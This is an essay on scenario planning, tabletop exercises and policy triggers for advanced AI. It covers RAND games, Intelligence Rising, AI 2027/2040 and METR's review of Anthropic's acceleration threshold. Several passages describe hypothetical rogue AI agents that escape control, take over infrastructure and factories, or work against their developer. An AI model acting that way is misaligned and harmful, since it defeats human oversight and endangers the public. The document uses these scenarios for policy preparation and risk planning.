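Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks. An expert briefs the players and takes questions, but nobody knows who is responsible.

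The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, so the players have to guess the agents' goals.

This is good new information because it changes what the players should do. China is a suspect in the first turn, but in the second the United States needs its help. An announcement that the death toll had risen to 40 would have added drama without forcing anyone to reconsider. Before the exercise, organisers should note which decision each planned announcement could change, and cut any that couldn't change one.

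The benefits office's exercise might open on a Monday morning in March 2029, when the claims system stops and the supplier promises a fix by noon. After 40 minutes of play, the scenario moves to Thursday, and the supplier admits that the repair will take three weeks. Half an hour later, the players learn that the outsourcing company they have just hired uses the same supplier.

RAND usually sets its games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, except where the scenario specifies a change. This saves time and keeps players focused on gaps in present arrangements. It also rules out questions about how institutions might have adapted by 2032.

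The players also receive courses of action written by their fictional staff. A group with two hours may need that help, but the list affects the results. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems. Players in all four runs then wanted a way to shut down the machines most at risk. They might well have thought of this themselves, but the design makes it hard to know. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking players to write down their own first step before they see the options.

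### Facilitating, recording and debriefing

A RAND facilitator mainly draws out disagreements and keeps the group moving towards a recommendation. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator also decides what happens, such as whether a government succeeds in nationalising a company or how safe a new AI system turns out to be. The three facilitators whose games Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed sometimes decided such things differently. Organisers of such games should agree on the most important rulings beforehand, or roll dice against stated odds so that players can see the assumption.

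Playing in person helps. The Intelligence Rising facilitators found that players around a table were less distracted and came up with more creative actions. They also found the whole story harder to follow online, where several video calls and private messages ran at once. They did not think the stories themselves came out differently.

Someone other than the facilitator should take notes. RAND's notetakers record both what players say they need and what the discussion implies they need. The implied needs are partly the notetaker's interpretation, so they should be marked as such. The most useful record of a decision gives the time, who made it, what they knew, and who objected. It also has to be written promptly. Facilitators filled in the form describing what happened for only 17 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, so the published patterns rely heavily on their memories.

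At the end of a RAND game, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first response in light of what they learned later. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. The best time to ask these questions is right after the game, while players still remember why a bad decision seemed sensible.

NASA, which runs tabletop exercises on asteroid impacts, has a helpful outline for the written report. It covers what went well, how well people shared information and understood their roles, and any gaps in policy, capability, communication or technology. It also covers whether each gap is worth closing. Organisers of AI exercises badly need to consider this, because players can ask for things without paying for them. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five sets of plans from four two-hour sessions, but don't say what any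 of them would cost. An organiser could give the players twelve such proposals and enough money for three.

### What RAND's players did

The clearest result from Robot Insurgency is that the players' responses to different attackers were incompatible, because they could not mobilise against China while asking for its help. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to stop China acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

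Players therefore wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker much faster. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting power and water systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Fear of another attack pushed them towards more aggressive choices.

RAND's format can't show how China might react to a wrong guess, which is the most dangerous consequence of making one. If the players mistakenly mobilise against China in the first turn, Beijing has a week to react before they learn of their error. But RAND scripts that week in advance, and nobody plays China. A longer game with a Chinese team could show whether anyone would still be willing to cooperate with Washington.

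Players also lacked clear authority over the machines they wanted to turn off, because private companies own most of them and some of those companies are abroad. The government would even depend on the owners of infected networks to find out what the AI was doing. Players didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the scale of the threat might require it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

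Players in one run noticed that a rogue AI on this scale would probably have compromised the phone and data networks. Officials might then have no safe way to coordinate the response, a problem that affects almost every other plan.

Predd and colleagues ran Two Moonshots, an exercise that involves no attack, six times. In the scenario, US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and many wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

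As in RAND's 2024 wargames, the players' advice then depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A player who thinks the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage will conclude from the company's announcement that Washington has to act almost at once, while one who sees the announcement as one milestone among many can wait for tests. Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

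Before the discussion, a facilitator can have all players write down what they think the company has built and how many months remain before it matters. Otherwise two people may spend an hour arguing about energy regulation when they actually disagree about how soon it will matter.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely makes biological attacks easier or changes the threat completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. This is a stronger recommendation than one that depends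 on settling those disagreements, because it would be useful whichever side is right.

The largest published set of results concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 26 games played by people from government, business and civil society between April 2025 and May 2026. Some games used a scenario called Economic Crisis, and the rest used one called Business and Civil Society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

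This wide agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the games begin from the premise that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption and the players were agreeing about what would follow. A discussion also can't measure how fast people would lose their jobs and find new ones. A labour ministry would learn more from a narrower result, such as which payment the players expected to fail first and how many claims it could handle.

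Smith and colleagues call the Robot Insurgency results an initial view and acknowledge that they made small changes to the scenario between runs. They plan to wait until they have many more runs of each scenario before judging which policies are best.

### An AI race with rules

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between language-based AI and AI that learns by trial and error. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. If a team keeps an action secret, the facilitator tells only that team the result.

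Every team has a budget and soft, hard and cyber power. New AI applications create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions everybody loses. The last level of research leads to "radically transformative AI", which changes society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did.

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024, mostly with 8 to 12 players. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students. At least 39 games included players who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. The study's preprint (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve patterns that the facilitators saw repeatedly. Teams regularly stole each other's models and research secrets. Companies sided with their home governments, and the bloc losing the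 race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the final level together. Conflict over Taiwan came up often but did not usually decide the outcome, and cuts in chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. Companies told governments that safety mattered and then gave it a low priority internally. Teams generally cooperated only when a government forced them to, and even then they often deceived each other.

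The rules may have produced some of these patterns. The facilitators report that companies outpaced governments in most games, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Players rarely managed to act early enough, but the games can't show that real companies would move so fast.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no rule that forces a company to side with its home country, so that pattern reflects the players more than the rules. It still shows what people interested in AI strategy expect. Half of the games took place in Britain, five were at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common, and most groups heard of the game by word of mouth.

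All three facilitators also helped to design the game and write the study. They say that running it made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They may have learned this from hundreds of players, who showed them moves they had not thought of, or they may have grown more confident in their own assumptions after watching those assumptions play out dozens of times. An organiser can guard against such false confidence by bringing in a facilitator who did not help write the game and asking them to record every ruling they find hard to justify.

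### Games that feed a story or protect a company

The AI Futures Project draws on its tabletop exercises for stories such as *AI 2027*, and now starts the exercises in that story's April 2027. If the game follows the story up to then, players begin after the Chinese theft, with AI that writes code better than OpenBrain's best programmers. They can explore what a president or a chief executive might do next, but they can't question how the world got there. A group that doubts this starting point could start earlier or leave out the theft.

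The project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, also draws on tabletop exercises. It describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040, roughly the opposite of what happens in *AI 2027*. Exercises can therefore suggest plausible moves both for scenarios that end in disaster and for ones that avert it. Scenario writers still decide which moves to include, so "informed by tabletop exercises" doesn't mean the exercises confirmed the scenario.

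Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attack might come from a criminal using available models or from AI agents that escape a company's internal tests. OpenAI told *Axios* that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

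The planners assume that the public will turn on the companies and that Democrats in Congress will try to shut AI down quickly. They expect a shutdown to be difficult because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download powerful open-weight models. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, so the political part of the exercise's opening scenario is now realistic.

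As Curi describes it, the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws politicians consider after a disaster. Companies have good reason to rehearse this, but RAND's players wanted something different from them in a similar crisis. The players thought the government would have to work out quickly what the AI was and how to stop it, and might need help from the companies' experts. If the companies and the government rehearse separately, both could be counting on the same few engineers and executives. A joint exercise would reveal this and test whether a company facing lawsuits would hand over what the government asks for.

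### Telling a finding from an effect of the design

A tabletop exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, however many times it is run. Every Robot Insurgency group faced a rogue AI because RAND wrote one into the scenario. Players can easily forget this after treating the event as real for two hours. Organisers could ask them to estimate the crisis's likelihood privately before and after play. If the estimates rise, the exercise has probably made the crisis more vivid, since it gave players no new evidence about how often such crises happen.

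Players also have nothing at stake. Someone playing the defence secretary can recommend preparing for war over Taiwan without putting anyone in danger. Real officials might be more cautious because lives and careers depend on their decisions, or more reckless because they are frightened and haven't slept. Planners can't tell which from a game, so they should put little weight on how aggressive the players were. They can put more weight on the reasons players gave, and the most on findings that don't depend on who played. For example, if nobody can find a legal power to order a company to turn off its robots, lawyers can check afterwards whether one exists.

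Many findings can be checked against the real arrangements. If players say a plan is missing, someone can look for it. If two players claim authority over the same decision, their departments can agree in writing which of them has it. An unexpected move needs a different test, because the player may have found a flaw in the game's rules rather than in the real arrangements. The organisers should describe the move to someone who would have to carry it out and ask what would stop them.

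### Repeating the exercise with different openings

Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the networks needed for the response might be compromised. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing a problem like this, a single run would miss it 75% of the time. Four runs would catch it at least once 68% of the time (1 − 0.75^4), and ten runs would catch it 94% of the time. This is a strong argument for short exercises. Ten two-hour games take 20 hours of play, about the same as three long days, and involve ten different groups.

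Repeating a game unchanged can't show which parts of the opening mattered. RAND plans to vary the capabilities players have, for example by giving some groups a fast way to identify the attacker or better-protected infrastructure. If those groups still choose badly, the new capability may not be worth buying. RAND also intends to ask players to criticise a draft response plan.

RAND ran its exercise on cyberwar with Iran six times, revising it along the way. Revising a game between runs helps improve it but makes the results hard to compare, because the players and the scenario change together. Once a game works reasonably well, organisers should hold the design constant and vary one thing at a time.

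Even then, they need to be careful with small numbers, because a handful of runs can reveal a very large effect but not a moderate one. Suppose eight groups play Robot Insurgency, and four of them know who the attacker is. One of those four recommends mobilising against China, compared with three of the four that don't know. This is weak evidence that the uncertainty caused the difference. If the same four groups would have recommended mobilising whichever opening they got, chance alone would put three or more of them in the uncertain half 24% of the time (17/70). If all four uncertain groups recommended mobilising and none of the others did, the figure would be only 1.4% (1/70).

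Organisers can get more data from the same runs by having players write down a recommendation privately before anyone speaks. With 12 players in each of eight groups, that gives 96 separate answers instead of eight group decisions. Organisers can also compare these answers with the group decisions to see how often a confident chair changed everybody's mind.

The openings should also differ in who or what is to blame. Anyone who has read about RAND's Robot Insurgency will suspect an AI as soon as the robots misbehave, so in other versions the attacker could be a criminal gang or China. At least one version should be a false alarm. For example, the benefits office's supplier could fix the fault by noon, as it promised, and players who sent every clerk back to manual processing at ten would have to explain the consequences.

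## Testing a policy against the scenarios and setting triggers for action

A scenario affects a decision only when somebody tests a policy against it, as UK departments can do with *AI Scenarios 2030*. Planners can start by testing one policy against one scenario, which takes little work and catches some of the worst mistakes. They can then compare several policies across all the scenarios and prepare actions to take if a particular warning sign appears.

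### Writing the story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* tests an AI policy by asking its proponent to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the proponent asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its own interests. If a government would gain by breaking a treaty, the proponent has to explain why it doesn't, or let it break the treaty and work out what follows.

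One of the project's examples is retraining, which a government might plan because workers displaced by earlier waves of automation moved into new jobs. The project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal if AI can do all office work as well as people can. Former clerks would then look for manual jobs, or for jobs where customers want to deal with a person. The author has to estimate how many such jobs there are, and how soon automated AI researchers will build robots for the manual ones. Retraining could still be a good proposal in a future like the UK's Slow Burn, where AI mostly takes junior office work.

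Another example is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. The project tests it in the world of *AI 2027*, at the point where OpenBrain's AI has made research 50 times as fast and may be working against the company. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind, so the company can either continue and risk losing control of the AI, or shut it down and lose its lead. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice, since there may be no courts left to hear the case if OpenBrain loses control. The project accepts that liability could work much better against criminal misuse of AI, where courts and companies would survive the harm. Two officials who disagree about liability may therefore find that they disagree because they expect different kinds of disaster.

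The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of writing scenarios. Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts its author is sure of or which parts are essential to the argument. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Authors may become more confident because they have written something concrete, while still confused about the parts they skipped. The project thinks the biggest risk is anchoring on one scenario, and recommends writing several with different starting points.

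The question about incentives also has a weakness. One reader commented under the essay that American tariffs and export controls seem to follow leaders' moods more than any national interest. The project allows actors to behave irrationally in a scenario if the author gives the reason. A planner could go further and write a second version in which one leader acts out of anger or pride. If the policy fails only in that version, it depends on that leader staying calm.

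If a policy's own supporters can't write a plausible story in which it solves the problem, they should probably change it. Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because an author can usually find some future that suits even a bad policy.

### A recommended path to 2040

The project applied this test to its own recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The two governments make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each government also gains the ability to destroy the other's AI computing power, knowing that the other would retaliate in kind. The project doesn't expect governments to adopt the deal it recommends, but it does predict what would follow if they did.

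Writing the story led the authors to change their plan. They wanted both countries to pause before AI outperformed the best programmers, but realised that each government would need a way to check that the other had paused, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This is useful even to people who reject the rest of the plan, because any agreement to limit AI would need similar technology, and work on it would have to start years before the signing.

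*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan gives the American and Chinese governments no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because safety tests before release can't cover what the AI learns later. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a mutual ban. The reviewer argues that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and that neither country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps a dispute would go through before anyone destroys anything.

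The plan's team replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. It argued that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's point that governments might refuse to sign.

The reviewer also doubts that China would want the deal. The scenario assumes that China expects to fall far behind, but the reviewer puts the current American lead at about eight months and isn't sure it will grow. The reply is that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries must want the deal at the same time, and a change in the lead makes one keener and the other less keen.

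The third objection concerns surveillance. To verify the deal, governments would gain physical access to most AI activity, at a time when people use AI for nearly everything. The reviewer says that for every chip on which AI companies are barred from storing what users write, the plan allows a million chips with no guarantee of privacy. According to the reply, the alternatives would be worse for privacy, and the plan would still work if a much larger share of the chips were private.

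Friedman's more basic criticism, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that a stress test can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years. Together these figures imply only a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the plan and the agreement survives the decade in good condition.

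Plan A's low probability doesn't make it a wrong recommendation for a president, who would raise its chances by adopting it, but it matters to everyone else. A Canadian ministry can't bring about a deal between Washington and Beijing, so it should treat Plan A as one future in its set and prepare mainly for others. It should also add branches that the scenario leaves out. One reader of the launch post noted that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, although it has legal powers that might allow this.

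Critics can find these faults partly because the plan is so detailed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through rival proposals in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. Without them, a reader can't tell whether Plan A has more problems than its rivals or whether its problems are just easier to see.

### Comparing policies by regret

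A ministry usually has to choose a policy before it knows which future it will face. **Regret** is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the future that occurs.

Suppose a labour ministry is preparing for AI to displace office workers. It could wait, set up a support scheme that starts automatically when job losses reach an agreed level, or launch a full programme now. The table gives invented costs in billions of pounds, including the harm to workers, and shows the regret for each option in brackets.

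| Policy | Slow change | Steady change | Sudden change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (5) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Support scheme with a trigger | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 40 (10) | 10 |
| Full programme now | 30 (30) | 30 (15) | 30 (0) | 30 |

If change is sudden, the full programme is the best choice, at a cost of 30. Waiting costs 100, so its regret is 70. The triggered scheme is cheapest only if change is steady, but it never costs over 10 more than the best choice. A ministry that wants to minimise its largest regret would choose the triggered scheme, and wouldn't need to estimate probabilities.

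That rule gives a very unlikely future as much weight as a likely one, so the ministry should also check which probabilities would change the answer. If we consider only the slow and sudden futures, and *p* is the probability of the sudden one, waiting costs 100*p* on average. The triggered scheme costs 5(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 5 + 35*p*, so it is cheaper than waiting when *p* is above about 8%. The full programme becomes the cheapest only when *p* is above about 71%. An official who puts the chance of sudden change at 15% and one who puts it at 60% can therefore support the same policy.

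The answer depends on which scenarios are in the table. Without the sudden one, waiting and the triggered scheme tie, each with a largest regret of 5. A ministry that considered only gradual change would have no reason in this table to prefer the triggered scheme.

The table also assumes that the trigger works. If the warning comes too late, the ministry pays 5 for the scheme and still suffers the full damage of 100. The scheme's largest regret is then 75, so the full programme becomes the safer choice. Let *q* be the chance that the warning comes in time when change is sudden. The scheme beats waiting only when *p* × *q* is above about 8%. If *q* is 50%, sudden change has to be at least 15% likely before the scheme is worth setting up.

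### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Uncertainties combine into far more than three possible futures. **Robust decision making**, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to search through them. Analysts start with a plan and a model of how it would perform. They run the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, mark the runs in which the plan fails, and look for the few conditions those runs share. Then they revise the plan to cope with those conditions and search again. In a reverse stress test, people also work back from failure, but they usually think of the causes themselves.

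Lempert and David Groves used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's existing plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, less imported water was available and less rain soaked into the ground to refill its wells. This was much more useful to the agency than a general warning about climate change, because the agency could watch for those conditions and invest in recycling water.

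The earlier table of unemployment caused by AI has only eight cases, so the ministry can check a policy against each one by hand. The cases differ in how quickly AI displaces 10% of workers and how quickly the jobless find work. If the ministry's support fund can cope with 3 percentage points of extra unemployment, it fails in five of the eight cases. A fund that can cope with 4 points fails in three: both one-year cases, and the two-year case in which people are slow to find work. If displacement takes two years, the larger fund is enough only if people find jobs quickly, and the ministry has some influence over that.

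Someone chose which eight cases to include, so five failures do not mean a 62.5% chance of failure. The computer also searches only the futures its model can produce. The unemployment equation does not include banks, so no number of runs would produce a mortgage crisis. Planners still have to write scenarios with sudden breaks to find out what the model is missing.

Lempert's method finds the weak points of a plan. **Adaptive pathways**, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed for Dutch water management, sets out what to do when conditions approach one of them. Each policy has a tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer achieves its aim. A dyke might protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, whether that happens in 2060, as in one scenario, or in 2100, as in another. Planners then map which measures could follow, how long each takes to prepare, and which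 early choices would rule out later ones.

This suits AI well, because people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on the order of policy responses. A labour ministry might offer help with job searches until AI displaces 0.1% of the workforce a month, then retraining until the rate reaches 0.3%, and then payments to replace lost wages. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 could both support this plan. The map would also show choices that are hard to reverse, such as the benefits office dismissing its experienced clerks.

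AI could advance too quickly for the comparison with sea level rise to hold. The sea rises slowly enough for engineers to finish one measure before they need the next, but AI could pass two of the ministry's tipping points while the ministry is still hiring people to run the retraining courses.

### Choosing an indicator, a threshold and an action

A **trigger** is a measurable sign, agreed in advance, that sets off a prepared action. To set one, planners choose an indicator, a threshold at which to act, and the action. They then have to check that the warning would leave enough time to complete the action.

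Suppose AI settles 5% of insurance claims without a human check, and a ministry expects serious job losses once that share reaches 40%, which would take three doublings. Official figures appear two months late and the support scheme takes 12 months to launch, so the ministry needs 14 months' warning.

If the share doubles every six months, a threshold of 5% gives 18 months' warning, which is enough. If it doubles every three months, the same threshold gives only nine. To get the 14 months it needs at that speed, the ministry would have to lower the threshold to about 1.6%, and a single insurer's trial might then trigger it. Planners often look for earlier signals when it would be easier to make the response faster. Here, the ministry would do better to pass the law and test the payment system in advance. If that cut the launch to six months, the ministry would need only eight months' warning,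 and the 5% threshold would work at either speed.

A good indicator is also hard to dispute. The reviewer of Plan A points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. It would work much less well if the signal were a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Signs of dangerous AI progress are closer to that kind of verdict, so triggers should rely on several measurements where possible.

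Staff surveys are quick but can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research, and found that a survey of how staff used the company's AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

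Someone also needs the authority and money to carry out the action. If officials only start discussing what to do once the threshold is crossed, the calculation should include the time that discussion takes.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it applies if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version.

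For that assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Their main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

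Planners often forget to write the rule that decides whether an estimate of 1.9 counts as reaching a threshold of 2. If the trigger requires the best estimate to reach 2, the result falls just short. If it requires the whole interval to be above 2, the result falls far short. If it requires only that 2 be reasonably possible, the trigger has already been met. Planners should choose the rule before they see the data, based on which mistake would do more harm.

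The figure also depends on the choice of models. Bot Mutiny reports that including every developer's models lowered it to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The figure also depends on which stage of the work the indicator measures. Cotra assumes that progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic improvement grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up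 of about 12 times. Researchers' work would therefore reach a threshold of "twice as fast" much earlier than overall progress would.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the current speed-up. Outsiders can therefore partly check the first condition of the trigger, but they must rely on METR's judgment for the second.

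They also have to take its word on how much time is left. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

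A government watching only released products could have missed the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the data from public models fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic had not released. A government using this indicator would therefore need companies' internal results, perhaps through a confidential report to a few officials.

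### False alarms and thresholds that move

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send money to households automatically when unemployment, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. The indicator had an excellent record of identifying past recessions. It crossed the threshold in mid-2024, and no recession followed.

A trigger can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose sudden displacement has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and an indicator detects it 90% of the time but also goes off in 20% of the years when nothing happens. Over 100 years it would give 9 real alarms and 18 false ones, or two false alarms for every real one. If responding in time reduces the cost from 105 to 40, as in the ministry's table, each real alarm saves 65. If each false alarm wastes 20, the two false alarms waste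 40, so the trigger is still worth having. It would be worth having with up to three false alarms for every real one.

Officials may stop responding after a second false alarm. Planners can reduce this risk by dividing the response into stages. At 5% of claims, the ministry might test its payment system and tell employers what information it will need. At 10%, it could start paying people who have already lost their jobs, and expand the scheme only if dismissals are also rising. Each stage should have a rule for ending it, since officials will hesitate to start a programme they don't know how to stop.

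Organisations may also move a threshold as they approach it, by raising the number, changing the measure or asking for more evidence. The downsides of acting are far off when they set the threshold but immediate when they reach it, while the danger is still uncertain.

Companies can also report being just below a trigger. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic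 risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public (its S-1) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded on 6 November that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. It could do this because the policy includes the words "or expect", which let a company act before the evidence is complete but also make the date a matter of judgement.

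About three months passed between the August report and that statement. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. On that assumption, a government that waited for Anthropic's announcement would have lost about a quarter of its warning time.

Moving a threshold is sometimes right. If the ministry finds that AI settles 15% of insurance claims and hardly anyone has lost a job, the 5% threshold was too low. The ministry should be able to raise it, but could agree in advance that any change takes effect only after six months. It could also ask an outside body to take the measurement, and require anyone proposing a change to present new evidence about the danger, since the ministry already knew the downsides of acting when it set the threshold.

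## Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

A scenario exercise could help a benefits office in four ways. Managers might form more accurate beliefs, such as by learning that their backup contractor uses the same AI supplier. They might change a plan and keep more clerks. They might restore payments faster when the AI system fails, and over several years fewer claimants might go without money. Each of these can happen without the next. For example, managers might learn about the shared supplier but have no budget for clerks. Researchers have mostly studied the effect on beliefs, which they can measure on the day of the exercise.

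### Experiments on beliefs

Planners often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. Schoemaker tested this in experiments published in 1993. MBA students estimated figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, so they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts of things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students in a control group.

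Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only one other experiment on scenarios and managers' judgement, and its participants were students. In that experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. The students also rated their decisions as better, but people who have just spent hours on an exercise may want to believe it helped.

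Scenario exercises made experts' probability estimates less consistent in Philip Tetlock's research for the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts imagined different ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib (2006). This fits the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easier to imagine.

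The effect was stronger for experts than for non-specialists, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. LeCompte adds, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, that more detail made the effect worse. The effect was also strongest among the open-minded thinkers Tetlock calls foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters. The more dogmatic "hedgehogs" tended to dismiss the odd scenarios and return to their original figures.

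Suppose that after an AI exercise an official gives slow progress a 50% chance, steady progress 60% and take-off 48%, which also adds up to 158%. Dividing each figure by 1.58 brings the total to 100% but leaves take-off at 30%. If the official had put take-off at 10% before the exercise, the exercise has tripled the estimate without supplying any evidence. The wage insurance scheme pays for itself if the chance of take-off is above one in six, so this change would reverse the decision. Organisers can compare estimates from before and after an exercise and ask participants which new fact or argument led to any large change.

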